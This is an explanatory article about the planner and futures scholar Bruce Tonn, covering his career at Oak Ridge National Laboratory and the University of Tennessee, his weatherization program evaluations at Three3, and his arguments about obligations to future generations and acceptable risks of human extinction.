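# Bruce Tonn: a career in energy research and the study of human extinction

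## Who is Bruce Tonn, and where has Tonn worked?

Bruce Tonn is an American planner and futures scholar, and the president of Three3 (pronounced "ThreeCubed"), a nonprofit research organisation in Knoxville, Tennessee. Tonn previously worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre near Knoxville, and taught at the University of Tennessee.

Bruce Tonn has worked on both energy research and the obligations of people alive today to distant generations. The energy research focuses on programmes that reduce energy use in the homes of low-income families, and on how those programmes affect the families' health. Tonn considers preventing human extinction one of those obligations to distant generations, and Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, put the highest acceptable risk of extinction at 10^-20, or one chance in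 a hundred billion billion. The two subjects appear to have little in common, and an author's note from around 2021, Public Health Post's *Bruce Tonn*, moves from the energy research to Tonn's new book about extinction with the words "On a completely different topic".

Tonn's writing on extinction belongs to futures studies, the academic study of possible, probable and desirable futures. Its practitioners work with scenarios, trend analysis and argument, and mostly do not try to make single predictions. Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, define the field more narrowly, as "the holistic analysis of trends to understand continuity and change". Their example is fertility. The worldwide rate was 2.3 children per woman in 2021 and about 2.2 in 2024, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. A futurist asks what would happen if that trend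 continued. Workforces would age, tax revenue would fall, and if the rate fell below replacement and never recovered, there would eventually be no people. The futurist then asks who could do something about it now. Tonn and Tonn also want futurists to go beyond analysing trends and press present generations to meet their obligations to later ones.

### Education

According to a biography from Smart Cities Connect, a conference on city technology, Tonn earned a bachelor's degree in civil engineering at Stanford, then a master's in city and regional planning at Harvard and a doctorate in urban and regional planning at Northwestern University. The library record for Tonn's *Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction* (2021) lists the full name as Bruce Edward Tonn and the birth year as 1955.

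Tonn's published biographies contain almost no other dates. They omit the years of the three degrees, the subject of the doctoral dissertation, and the years in which Tonn joined and left Oak Ridge and the university, moved between departments there, or became president of Three3. The order of the posts therefore has to come from documents that place Tonn somewhere in a particular year, such as a journal paper, a staff list or the front matter of a book.

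Planning, in the sense of these degrees, is the profession that prepares public decisions about land use, transport, the environment and the economic development of towns and regions. According to *Planning for the (very) long run*, an article from the Canadian urban affairs outlet Spacing, Tonn praised planners as generalists at a conference at Dalhousie University in Halifax and called planning the only established public function with a long-term focus. Politicians and economists, in this account, have specialised training that favours short-term results. "Only" seems too strong, since foresters and people who manage nuclear waste also have to think many decades ahead. Most city plans look 25 or 50 years ahead, and Tonn asked the audience to plan for the next hundred, thousand or even tens of thousands of years.

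The planning degrees are also relevant to the energy research. Evaluating a public programme means finding out whether it does what its designers promised, and planners learn to study such programmes together with the people they affect. Civil engineering has a plainer connection, because insulation and heating repairs are changes to buildings, which engineers understand. I infer these connections from the subject matter; Tonn does not claim them in these biographies. It is harder still to separate what Tonn learned at Harvard from what Tonn learned at Northwestern, because both degrees were in the same field.

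### Planners at an energy laboratory

Oak Ridge is one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which are large, permanent research centres that the government funds and outside contractors run. The Washington Times' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, a short profile with text from Wikipedia, describes it as the department's largest science and energy laboratory. Its scientists and engineers do basic and applied research in areas including clean energy, environmental restoration and national security.

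Tonn's doctorate in urban planning is relevant to the work of Oak Ridge National Laboratory because an energy technology has to work outside the laboratory. People decide whether to buy it, local officials decide whether to allow it, and a government agency may be paying for it and want to know what it got for the money. According to the laboratory's *Society-Technology Interactions*, one of its teams includes anthropologists, economists and planners, who run surveys, observe communities, build economic models and evaluate how well federal and local programmes work. The team describes its role as that of an "honest broker", meaning that it supplies analysis to decision-makers without taking a side.

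Amy Wolfe, another planner who later led the team, also took this route. She has a master's degree in regional planning and a doctorate in anthropology, and has worked at the laboratory since 1985, according to a curriculum vitae that Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2018) published.

Tonn's earliest dated post in these documents is from 1988, when *Philosophical Aspects of 500-Year Planning* (Tonn, 1988) listed an address in the laboratory's Energy Division. The paper, published in *Environment and Planning A*, discusses the philosophical basis for "500-year planning", Tonn's term for dealing with environmental problems that threaten societies over centuries. Tonn was therefore already writing about obligations to future generations while working in a division set up for energy research.

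The next firm date for Tonn at the laboratory is October 2005, seventeen years later. An archived staff page from that month, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences*, lists Tonn among 23 researchers. Their stated purpose was to develop methods, carry out analyses and produce tools for problems where science, technology, society and policy meet. Their subjects ranged from energy systems and transport to emergency management. Tonn was not among the named leaders of the five groups, and the page doesn't show which group Tonn belonged to. The simplest reading is that Tonn worked at the laboratory throughout those years, but the two dates don't prove it.

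The laboratory's records include Tonn's work on both energy and extinction. Its website lists *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, Tonn's paper on ethical obligations in the *Journal of Cosmology*, among its staff's publications. The listing is not evidence that the Department of Energy paid for research on extinction, because a publications database usually includes whatever the staff report.

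### Two posts at once

For part of this time, Tonn was both a senior researcher at Oak Ridge and an associate professor in the University of Tennessee's School of Planning in Knoxville, according to a short profile on Invitation to ETI's *Who We Are* page. Invitation to ETI is a project that the professor Allen Tough founded to invite contact from extraterrestrial intelligence.

The page was last updated on 31 October 2004, but the profile may be older. In November 2003, a former interim director of the planning programme called it a department and wrote that it was originally named the "Graduate School of Planning". The "School of Planning" in Tonn's profile could be an outdated title or an informal one. The 2005 staff list confirms at least the laboratory part of the description.

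Holding both posts was less unusual than it sounds, because the university and the laboratory are close neighbours and had worked together for decades. FORNL (2024), a presentation from a society of friends of the laboratory, describes an agricultural research laboratory that the university ran with the US Atomic Energy Commission, where researchers studied cows exposed to nuclear fallout. By the early 1950s the university had nuclear-related courses in economics, sociology and political science as well as in chemistry, engineering and physics. According to FORNL's note on its board members, the physicist Lee Riedinger directed a joint programme called the Science Alliance in the 1980s and helped lead the university's successful bid, with the research organisation Battelle, for the contract to run Oak Ridge. The resulting company, UT-Battelle, was running the laboratory by the time of the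 2005 staff list.

Some researchers at each institution also worked at the other. Wolfe worked mainly at the laboratory but held a part-time research post at the university from 1992 to 1997. Some students in the planning programme did internships at Oak Ridge. For someone in Tonn's position, the two jobs would have fitted together fairly well, since the laboratory had contracts, data and colleagues from engineering and the natural sciences, and the university had students and more freedom to choose a subject. It is not known how Tonn divided the working week or which employer paid for what.

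### From planning to political science

By 2013 Tonn was in the university's Department of Political Science. The planning programme had been in trouble for years, which helps explain the change.

In 1997, the Knoxville weekly Metro Pulse reported in *UT's first steps in revamping itself* that the University of Tennessee was looking at whether planning could survive on its own. Fewer than half of the students in each class were finishing the degree, partly because employers hired them after they had completed their courses but before they had written a thesis. The low completion rate therefore also reflected demand for the students. The university meant to keep the degree, but probably not as a separate school. One option was to combine planning with the political science department's public administration programme, perhaps inside a new policy institute.

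Six years later the programme was under review again. David Patterson, its interim director from 1995 to 2000, argued for saving it in a November 2003 newspaper column, *Planning Should Stay at UT*, and admitted to a strong bias. Patterson wrote that the programme had two full-time teachers left and depended on part-time help from other university staff and local planners. The administration had stopped recruiting a first-year class and halted the search for a new head until the chancellor decided whether the programme would continue. Patterson thought two more full-time teachers and a head who also taught would be enough to satisfy the accreditation board. But money was short across the university. Metro Pulse (2003) had reported two weeks earlier that a possible five percent cut in state funding would cost the Knoxville campus $8 million, far more than closing the programmes then on its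 list would save.

The rescue did not last, and the University of Memphis now has the only planning school in the state, according to *Planning Schools / Higher Education*, a page from the planners' professional association, APA Tennessee.

The most likely explanation for Tonn's move is therefore that the planning programme closed and political science, which the university had considered as a partner in 1997, accepted Tonn. None of these articles mentions Tonn, who may have had other reasons. A change of interests is a less likely explanation, because in the Halifax lecture Tonn still spoke as a planner to planners while already teaching in political science. The report of that lecture is undated but refers to a 2006 Halifax city plan, so the lecture took place in 2006 or later.

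The 2013 date comes from the front matter of *Convergence of Knowledge, Technology and Society* (Roco, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2013). Tonn was one of the book's four editors and co-chaired the expert panel behind it, under the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. The panel studied how separate sciences and technologies, such as nanotechnology, biotechnology and computing, could combine to benefit society, and several US federal agencies funded the study. The list of panel members gives only the university as Tonn's affiliation. It gives two institutions for another member, so Tonn could have included Oak Ridge. Perhaps Tonn had left the laboratory by then, but many people with two jobs list only one.

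Tonn was later a Professor of Public Policy, according to the author's note for Tonn's 2021 book, which lists the post as a past one. The title fits Tonn's move to political science from an associate professorship in planning. The biographies do not connect Tonn with the Institute for a Secure and Sustainable Environment or the Baker Center, two Tennessee institutes where one might look for a policy scholar with these interests.

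### Three3

Three3 has had tax-exempt status since June 2014, according to US tax data in PlainCharity's *THREE3 INC*. It had close ties to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One of its founders, Erin Rose, is a social scientist who joined the laboratory in 2010 to develop a survey of the health and other benefits that families get from having their homes insulated and repaired. The laboratory's *Erin M Rose named '40 Under 40'* describes Rose as both a current staff member and a co-founder of Three3, so the nonprofit did not start out fully separate from the laboratory.

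*Health and Household Benefits Attributable to the Knoxville Extreme Energy Makeover (KEEM)*, a set of slides from October 2017, lists Tonn with Three3 (Tonn, Rose and colleagues, 2017). The slides also acknowledge the University of Tennessee's Center for Applied Research and Evaluation as a project partner, so the work with the university continued. Tonn was still president of Three3 in August 2025, when the *AMA Journal of Ethics* published Tonn's article with Christopher Tonn.

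## What did Tonn's energy research examine and find?

In most of his energy research, Tonn tried to find out whether a public programme had saved energy and whether the savings were worth the money. This is hard to tell from a household's bills alone, because a family burns less gas in a mild winter and more when a grandparent moves in. To isolate the effect of new insulation, an evaluator has to estimate how much energy the family would have used without it, usually by looking at similar homes that did not get the insulation.

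Suppose a group of homes used an average of 1,000 therms of gas in the year before insulation and 800 in the year after. (A therm is 100,000 British thermal units, or BTUs, a measure of heat.) The insulation seems to have saved 200 therms. But average use in a comparison group of homes that had no work done fell from 1,000 therms to 950 over the same period. The weather or the price of gas probably caused that drop of 50, and would have caused a similar one in the insulated homes. The insulation therefore saved about 150 therms, or 15% rather than 20%. This subtraction works only if the two groups are alike. If the insulated homes had more broken furnaces at the start, for example, their gas use might have changed differently even without insulation.

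### The State Energy Program

Schweitzer and Tonn (2005), in *An Evaluation of State Energy Program Accomplishments*, studied the State Energy Program, which gives federal money to every state for work ranging from building codes to carpools. Because every state takes part, they could not compare states with and without it. Instead, they asked each state and territory how many energy audits, building retrofits, workshop places and other services its projects had provided in the 2002 programme year, and all but one territory replied. They multiplied each count by an estimate, taken from earlier evaluations, of the energy that one audit or one workshop place saves, and then by local energy prices.

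The savings came to 47.6 trillion BTUs a year, about as much as 289,000 households use for everything except transport, and were worth $333.6 million. Each dollar of State Energy Program money saved $7.22 a year, but the programme supplied only $46.2 million of the projects' $540.9 million cost. The savings were $0.62 a year per dollar from all sources. This lower figure is fairer because all of that money helped to produce the savings, and even by that measure the projects would pay for themselves in under two years. Schweitzer and Tonn wrote that they could not say how much of this would have happened without the programme. The figures for savings per activity are also weak, because workshops and training made up 22% of the total, more than any other category, and it is hard to check what people do after a workshop.

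### Weatherization Works

Tonn could use actual energy bills to study the Weatherization Assistance Program, which pays for insulation, air sealing and heating repairs in low-income homes. In April 2009 the Department of Energy asked Oak Ridge to evaluate the programme nationally, for the first time since a study of its 1989 work. Congress had just raised the programme's funding from about $225 million a year to $5 billion over three years. *Weatherization Works* (Tonn, Carroll and colleagues, 2014) summarised twenty studies of the programme. They mostly covered 2008, the last programme year before the increase, when it reached 97,965 homes.

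The evaluators randomly chose 400 of the roughly 900 local agencies that weatherize homes and sampled a third of the homes on each agency's lists. They obtained gas and electricity bills for about 8,000 weatherized and comparison homes from more than a thousand utilities, and adjusted them for the weather. The comparison homes were ones that the agencies weatherized a year later, which was a sensible choice because those families had also applied and qualified. Bills for heating oil were too unreliable, so in oil-heated homes the evaluators measured how long the heating ran. For large apartment buildings, they had data only from New York City.

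Weatherization cut gas use in gas-heated single-family houses by 17.8%, or 182 therms from a starting point of 1,020. Electrically heated houses used 9.0% less electricity, and mobile homes generally saved less than houses. Weatherization lowered the average house's energy bills by $264 in the first year.

The evaluators put temperature loggers in a sample of homes to check whether people turned up the thermostat when heating became cheaper. Critics of efficiency programmes often argue that they do, and that this cancels some of the savings. Indoor temperatures rose by 0.14°F in the weatherized homes and fell by 0.13°F in the control homes, a difference too small to matter much.

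Whether the programme was worth its cost depends on what the calculation includes. The table gives amounts per home in 2013 dollars, with future savings converted to present value. Tonn and colleagues published the ratios of 1.59 and 4.72, and the other two follow from their figures.

| Benefits | Costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Energy savings, $4,890 | Insulation and other energy measures, $3,070 | 1.59 |
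| Energy savings, $4,890 | All costs, including administration, $4,695 | 1.04 |
| Energy savings and non-energy benefits, $22,156 | All costs, $4,695 | 4.72 |
| The same, without the value of avoided deaths, $16,829 | All costs, $4,695 | 3.58 |

The programme therefore roughly broke even on energy savings alone. The 1.59 figure also depends on the unusually low interest rates of 2013, which raise the present value of future savings. With the rates and price forecasts of 2008, it falls to about 1.4. For mobile homes, the figure was 1.03 even at the 2013 rates.

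### Putting a price on health

The case for the programme therefore rests mostly on its non-energy benefits, meaning gains other than lower energy use. Tonn had been interested in these for years, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Publications* page lists a 2002 literature review on them that he wrote with Schweitzer. In the national evaluation, cleaner air and lower water use were worth $3,118 per home, and benefits to health and household finances were worth $14,148, nearly three times the energy savings.

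Much of the evidence for the health benefits came from a telephone survey. Interviewers spoke to 665 households that were about to receive the work and 802 that had received it a year earlier, then interviewed both groups again about 18 months later. Among households that received the work between interviews, the share whose homes were draughty most or all of the time fell from 29.5% to 5.8%, and the share that found it hard to pay their utility bills fell from 75.1% to 49.1%. Respondents with asthma reported fewer hospital stays and emergency visits.

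Some of these gains shrink when the change among households weatherized earlier is subtracted, as in the invented example. In that group, the share struggling with utility bills also fell, from 59.1% to 42.1%, so weatherization might explain about 9 points of the 26-point fall. Disconnections of gas or electricity fell by almost the same amount in both groups. The improvement in draughts shrinks much less. The subtraction may remove too much, though, because the earlier group could still have been benefiting from its own weatherization.

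Putting a dollar value on such answers takes further assumptions. Tonn and colleagues priced twelve kinds of benefit and sorted them into three tiers by the strength of the data and methods behind them. The strongest tier accounts for $7,823 of the $14,148 total. They left out comfort and general well-being, which makes the total more conservative. But the largest single item is preventing illness from cold, at $3,911 per home, and all but $172 of that comes from avoided deaths, valued at $7.5 million each. It is odd that this item is in the strongest tier, because a survey of this size would pick up very few such deaths, if any, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how often cold kills.

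A group of economists soon disputed the headline ratio. In the University of Chicago's *Are the Benefits to the Weatherization Assistance Program's Energy Efficiency Investments Four Times the Costs?*, they objected to "dubious assumptions, invalid extrapolations" and a newly invented formula for measuring benefits. Their own experiment in Michigan, in which they encouraged a random selection of eligible households to apply, had found energy savings of only about $2,400 per household from work that cost about $4,600. ACEEE, an American group that promotes energy efficiency, replied that results from a few Michigan counties do not apply to the whole country. That is a reasonable point about the energy savings, but it does not settle the value of the health benefits.

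The Department of Energy defended the programme with a lower ratio of 1.4, which counted only energy savings. It also acknowledged that the ratio was just below 1 during the years of extra funding, which *Weatherization Works II* (Tonn, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) evaluated separately. Pacific Standard's *Weatherization Is Not a Government Conspiracy to Steal Your Money* also defended the programme, and described the health figures as benefits to low-income families, including $2,009 per household from reducing asthma triggers. In the Oak Ridge figures, only $157 of that goes to the household, and the rest goes to society, for instance through lower costs for health insurers.

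Weatherization probably improves some people's health. But the 4.72 figure is much less certain than the 17.8% saving in gas, which comes from thousands of actual bills.

### Three3's staff and funding

Tonn and several Oak Ridge colleagues continued the health research at Three3, which dates from 2014, when the national evaluation was nearing its end. The timing suggests that they founded it partly to continue that work. Three3's stated mission is wider and, according to the charity directory Give Freely, includes meeting ethical obligations to future generations, the subject of Tonn's other line of work.

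Three3 had ten employees in 2023, according to Intellispect, a site that compiles data on nonprofits. Erin Rose and Beth Hawkins, who worked on the Oak Ridge evaluation, are vice presidents. Michaela Marincic, a researcher, has led several of the recent studies.

Three3 calls itself a nonprofit research organisation, and it earns much of its money from work that could fairly be called consulting. In 2023 it took in $1,307,162 from programme services, which are work that a charity charges for, and $225,000 from grants and contributions, according to Cause IQ, which collects nonprofits' tax filings. Its clients have included the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity supplier. It has also worked with a consulting firm, Tohn Environmental Strategies, on a report about the health benefits of efficient homes. Unlike most consultants, Three3 publishes in academic journals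 and receives research money from foundations. For example, the JPB Foundation and Massachusetts utility programmes jointly sponsored its study of affordable apartment buildings (Tonn 2018, *Preliminary Findings*).

### The Knoxville Extreme Energy Makeover

Three3's best-documented early project was in its home city. TVA was paying for "Extreme Energy Makeovers" in seven communities to cut electricity use by 25% at no cost to residents. The homes had to be at least 20 years old, and the work could cost up to $10 per square foot. That allowed up to $12,000 for a 1,200-square-foot house, compared with an average of $4,695 in the national programme. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, gave Three3 a grant to study how the makeovers affected residents' health.

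Tonn and colleagues surveyed three groups by telephone in 2017: 150 households that had already had the work done, 88 that were about to have it done, and 191 on a waiting list that would not have it done during the study. They repeated the survey in autumn 2018. The table compares the newly treated homes with those on the waiting list, using preliminary results from December 2018. The last column subtracts the change in the waiting-list homes from the change in the newly treated homes.

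| | Treated, before and after | Waiting list, before and after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home sometimes at an unhealthy temperature | 51.2% → 15.2% | 42.6% → 28.6% | −22.0 points |
| Days of poor mental health in past month | 9.7 → 6.4 | 8.0 → 8.3 | −3.6 days |
| Days of poor sleep in past month | 15.3 → 12.1 | 13.7 → 11.7 | −1.2 days |
| Hard to pay energy bills | 76.1% → 51.3% | 65.4% → 52.8% | −12.2 points |
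| Went without buying food to pay energy bills | 35.2% → 28.8% | 46.1% → 39.6% | +0.1 points |

The homes clearly became more comfortable, and mental health improved greatly. Families also found their bills easier to pay, but the share that gave up food to pay them fell by the same amount in treated households as in those on the waiting list. Only 66 treated households and 91 on the waiting list had answered the second survey by then, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

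Tonn, Rose and colleagues published the final results in the journal *Building and Environment* in 2021 as *Health and financial benefits of weatherizing low-income homes*. According to a summary from Evidence for Action, the foundation's research programme, people in weatherized homes had fewer days of poor physical and mental health and could more easily afford their energy bills and prescriptions. Their homes also had less mould.

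The summary also recommends that weatherization programmes work with doctors and public health agencies to find the households that most need help. An earlier analysis of the untreated Knoxville households gives this some support. Tonn and colleagues sorted the households into six groups by their money problems, such as taking out short-term loans or being unable to afford a doctor. The best-off group, 36% of the households, averaged about one such problem. The worst-off 9% averaged more than seven, and their members reported roughly twice as many days of poor physical health.

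### Checking the surveys against other data

All the health results from Knoxville depend on what people told interviewers. Someone who has just received free repairs may feel better partly out of gratitude, or may want to please the person on the phone. Three3 has since extended the pricing of benefits and looked for evidence that doesn't depend on people's answers. *A dollar well spent (2024)* sets out a framework for pricing seventeen non-energy benefits, with examples from houses in the Southeast and apartment buildings in the Northeast and Midwest.

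The most direct check on the surveys came in 2026, when Marincic, Rose and two colleagues, including Tonn, used insurance claims to see whether people needed less medical care after their homes were weatherized. *Reductions in Medicaid Spending Associated with Income-Eligible Home Weatherization* examined Home Uplift, a TVA programme modelled on the federal one, using records from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The records covered 50 people in weatherized homes and nine in a control group. In the year after weatherization, average medical costs fell from $3,220 to $1,913 per person. But they also fell in the control group, from $3,494 to $2,271, so hardly any of the drop can be attributed to weatherization. The control group was too small for the comparison to show much either way.

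One result did reach statistical significance. Among 11 people aged 55 or over, the average number of claims fell from 43 to 21. This before-and-after comparison had very few participants and no control group of the same age. Marincic and colleagues also wrote that weatherization was associated with healthcare costs stabilising in the longer term. This is hard to reconcile with their models, in which costs dropped at first and then rose faster than before.

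In the same paper, Marincic and colleagues reanalysed survey answers from 779 people with statistical methods that adjust for differences between the groups. Before any work began, for example, 30.8% of the Home Uplift households had broken heating, against 14.4% of the control households. The adjusted estimates for sleep and mental health still favoured weatherization, but could have been due to chance. Those for physical health pointed slightly the other way. Marincic and colleagues called the findings "suggestive rather than confirmatory", which is fair. Three3 deserves credit for publishing them, since programmes like TVA's are a source of its income.

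Sensors also avoid the need for self-reports, at least about conditions in the home. *The Impact of Weatherization on Unhealthy Indoor Temperature and Humidity*, by Marincic, Tonn and Rose, drew on sensor readings from about 200 homes in Tennessee's four major cities. Three3 is also a partner in a University of Michigan study that monitors people's sleep along with the temperature and humidity of their homes. Tonn has led a related Three3 project, funded by a grant from TVA, to build a system that would alert older people and their friends and relatives to hazardous indoor conditions, according to Smart Cities Connect.

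## How did a planner at an energy laboratory come to study human extinction?

Judging by the order of the publications, Tonn came to study human extinction through environmental problems that last for centuries. In 1986, Tonn coined the term "500-year planning" for work on these problems. Over the next two decades, Tonn extended the planning horizon from centuries to the lifetime of the sun, and extinction became the main danger to avoid.

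Energy work can involve questions about the very distant future. Some radioactive waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so the Department of Energy has to make decisions that will affect people living then. The department later asked for outside advice on how to make these decisions fairly, and the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA 1997) replied that no discipline, including public administration, had commonly agreed principles for them. Tonn's term was already eleven years old by then, so the request cannot have prompted it, but the department did face the kind of question that Tonn was asking. In 2001 Tonn published a paper on institutions that could look after nuclear and hazardous waste sites over the long term.

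### A contract between generations

In *Philosophical Aspects of 500-Year Planning*, Tonn asked how to judge whether people alive today are meeting their obligations to later generations. He chose social contract theory as his basis, which holds that fair rules are those people would agree to under suitable conditions. The alternative was utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one that produces the most total well-being. Over 500 years, a utilitarian planner would have to estimate how many people will live and how well, and might accept severe harm to some of them if enough others gained.

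The conditions came from the American philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society from an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides from them whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not. Anyone could turn out to be among the worst off, so everyone has a reason to protect the worst off.

Tonn applied this to obligations across time. If the people behind the veil did not know whether they would live in 1988 or in 2488, they would probably agree on a limit to the risk that one generation may pass on to another. They would not let the people of 1988 bury waste in leaking drums, because they might have to live beside it in 2488, but they would not ban all industry, because they might have to live without it in 1988.

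Tonn's contract sets such a limit on the risks that people might endure because their ancestors abused the environment. It also guarantees "the possibility of existence for all potential individuals". Nobody could honour that guarantee literally, because every couple's decision about whether and when to have a child rules out other potential people. A more sensible reading is that no generation may make it impossible for later ones to exist. Under that reading, extinction would break the contract, so Tonn's 1988 paper about the environment already touched on his later subject.

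Tonn also discussed whether to treat future people as identifiable individuals or as countable groups. The choice matters because a large change in energy policy affects where people work and whom they meet, and therefore which children they have. A person living in 2488 after centuries of careless policy could hardly say that a careful policy would have been better for them, because they would probably never have existed under it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and a limit on the risk to whoever lives in 2488 avoids it.

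The contract also extends further into the future than Rawls's theory. Tonn and Tonn cite Rawls as saying that a just society must consider at least the next two generations, or perhaps 60 years.

### The Court of Generations

A contract with future generations needs someone to enforce it, and in 1991 Tonn proposed amending the US constitution to create a Court of Generations. He cites that proposal in *Philosophical, institutional, and decision making frameworks for meeting obligations to future generations* (Tonn, 2018), along with several later ones, including a 1996 design for future-oriented government and a 2005 paper on the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, as guardians of future generations.

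Future people could not bring a case before such a court or tell its judges what they want, so the judges would have to guess. The court would also be hard to create. A constitutional amendment needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and the court would restrain the behaviour of the voters who elect those politicians.

In *Futures sustainability*, Tonn (2007) went beyond a new court and proposed treating every national government as an experiment, which the world should stop and replace if it failed to protect the distant future. He gave the Court of Generations as an example of a change that a country could test. Testing 100 political systems 100 times each would require 10,000 experiments. With about 200 countries available at once and 300 years for each experiment, he calculated that the programme would take 15,000 years. But Tonn thought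 that humanity had at most 1,000 years to become sustainable before its technological civilisation collapsed, so he concluded that the experiments should start immediately.

This is the least convincing part of the paper. The scheme requires a body that can end a government its own citizens accept, and such a body could do great harm. The scheme is also hard to reconcile with the 1988 contract, because people living now would bear the risks of failed experiments for the benefit of people living later.

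### Leaving before the sun dies

According to a summary in Invitation to ETI, Tonn argued in the 1999 essay "Transcending Oblivion" that a primary goal for life on Earth should be to leave the solar system before the sun dies. Tonn did not think the departure was urgent, but worried that people alive today might use up what later generations would need for it, and so delay it by millions of years or prevent it.

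The obligations in the 1988 contract were to people, but Tonn was now concerned with "Earth-life", meaning all life that comes from this planet. He thought humans mattered partly because no other species can build spacecraft.

Tonn (2002), in *Distant futures and the environment*, turned this into an argument for protecting other species:

1. Humans have an obligation to keep Earth-life going, even after the Earth becomes uninhabitable.
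2. Doing so takes intelligence, and at present only humans might have enough of it.
3. If humans die out, a species with the necessary intelligence is unlikely to evolve again.
4. A catastrophic die-off of other species would lead to human extinction.
5. People must therefore prevent such a die-off.

Tonn presented the first four steps as assumptions. The fourth is the most open to doubt, since a few million people might survive on a handful of crops after most species had died out. In 2007 Tonn described how the collapse might happen. Species supply each other with food and oxygen, so if enough ecosystems failed, they could disrupt those supplies worldwide. Tonn also thought that probably few threats, if any, could kill everyone by themselves, and that an unlikely sequence of disasters was the greater danger. A die-off therefore seems more likely to make humanity vulnerable than to wipe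 it out, but that is still a good reason to prevent one.

### Earth-life's best bet

If Earth-life is what matters, and humans are destroying other species, Earth-life might do better without humans. Tonn accepted that if humans could not change their behaviour, it would be better for Earth-life if they died out soon and left time for something else to evolve.

Tonn answers by comparing two routes to leaving the solar system. In the first, humans survive and succeed. In the second, humans die out and new intelligent life has to both evolve and succeed, so the chance of this route working is the product of two probabilities. The numbers in this table are invented.

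| | Humans succeed | New intelligent life evolves | New life succeeds if it evolves | New life evolves and succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New life is as capable as humans | 10% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| New life is far more capable | 10% | 20% | 60% | 12% |

If a new intelligent species would be only as capable as humans, human survival is always the better choice, because the new species might never evolve. If it had a 20% chance of evolving, it would have to be more than five times as likely as humans to succeed before it became the better choice. Tonn thought it hard to justify believing this, because a new species could just as easily be worse than humans.

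That assumes we know as little about humans as about their unknown successors. We have plenty of evidence about humans, and much of it, such as nuclear weapons and the destruction of habitats, is discouraging. A pessimist could reasonably give the successors better odds, though five times better would be hard to justify. Tonn's comparison also understates the case for humans, because if they survive for now but fail later, another intelligent species might still evolve, unless humans have ruined the planet or too little time is left.

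### How small a risk is acceptable?

Tonn wanted the probability of extinction to guide plans covering the next 1,000 years. In his hypothetical example, people decide that the risk should never exceed one in 10 billion, then put more resources into survival when it rises above that limit and fewer when it falls below. He closed the paper by asking what the risk of extinction was and whether it was acceptable.

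Two years later, in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn derived limits from three obligations:

- **The Fairness Criterion.** The name recalls the 1988 contract, in which no generation may impose excessive risks on those that follow.
- **The Unfinished Business Criterion.** Humanity has projects that extinction would cut short. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, lists Tonn's paper among earlier works that hint at this idea, and notes how recently some of these projects began. Relativity and quantum mechanics, for instance, are only about a century old.
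- **The Maintaining Options Criterion.** Later generations should be able to choose their own way of life. Tonn and Tonn still include this among the obligations to future generations, alongside preventing extinction, leaving behind sustainable societies and protecting what is essential to being human.

Each criterion gave a limit at or below 10^-20. An ethical principle can produce so small a number through simple arithmetic, as in the following example, which uses invented numbers and is not Tonn's. Suppose that a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person is acceptable, and that the acceptable risk falls in proportion to the number of lives lost. For an event that kills 10 billion people, the limit is 10^-6 divided by 10^10, or 10^-16. If the event also prevents 10 billion births in every century for the next million years, the loss rises to about 10^14 lives and the limit falls to 10^-20.

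The 10^-20 figure depends heavily on the rule of proportion. To any one person, a one-in-a-million chance of dying with everyone else is no more dangerous than a one-in-a-million chance of dying alone, so someone who cares only about fairness to each individual could stop at 10^-6. Getting from there to 10^-20 requires adding up the losses, including those of people who would never be born, and philosophers disagree about whether never existing is a loss. Adding up losses is also a little awkward for Tonn, who in 1988 had preferred a contract to the utilitarian approach of adding things up.

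Tonn's very long horizon makes a strict limit easier to understand. A risk of one in 10 billion per year adds up to almost 10% over a billion years.

### When nature already exceeds the limit

The abstract of Tonn's paper gives a risk limit of 10^-20 without the time period needed to interpret it. A limit of 10^-20 per year would be a thousand times looser than the same limit per thousand years, the period Tonn used in related work. But natural risks alone probably exceed either limit.

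There have been five mass extinctions in roughly the last 450 million years, or about one every 100 million years. That gives a chance of about 10^-8 in any year. The resulting risk to humans would stay below 10^-20 per year only if people had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying out in each mass extinction. This is very hard to believe, given that the worst one killed about 96% of species.

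How long humans have survived also puts a rough upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. If the natural risk had been one in 100,000 per year, the species would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long, so the true rate is probably lower. But 300,000 years of survival can't show that the rate is anywhere near as low as 10^-20.

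In *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, also from 2009, Tonn wrote that humanity meets the standard for human extinction, though "by chance, not by design". If that standard is anywhere near 10^-20, Tonn was almost certainly wrong. The federal record of the paper lists the Energy Department's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy as its sponsor, though this may only be because the office paid for Tonn's regular work.

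Natural risks already exceed Tonn's limit, so it cannot serve the purpose he gave it in 2007. Under it, people should always put more into survival, but it provides no way to determine how much more. One could apply the limit only to risks that people create, which would fit the 1988 contract and its concern with ancestors who abuse the environment. But it would then give no reason to defend the planet against asteroids, which Tonn wanted to do, and it would still forbid almost any technology that could conceivably contribute to a global disaster. The limit is more useful as a statement that no measurable risk of extinction is acceptable.

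### Estimating the risk and deciding when to act

Tonn's next papers on the subject, written with Dorian Stiefel, dealt with these practical problems. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, pointed out that researchers and commissions had called the risk of extinction high without using a rigorous method to estimate it. They compared several methods, the simplest of which is to ask experts for a number. A Bayesian network breaks extinction into contributing events, such as a war followed by a famine, and estimates how likely each event is given the others. Other methods let experts give a range when the evidence does not support a single figure.

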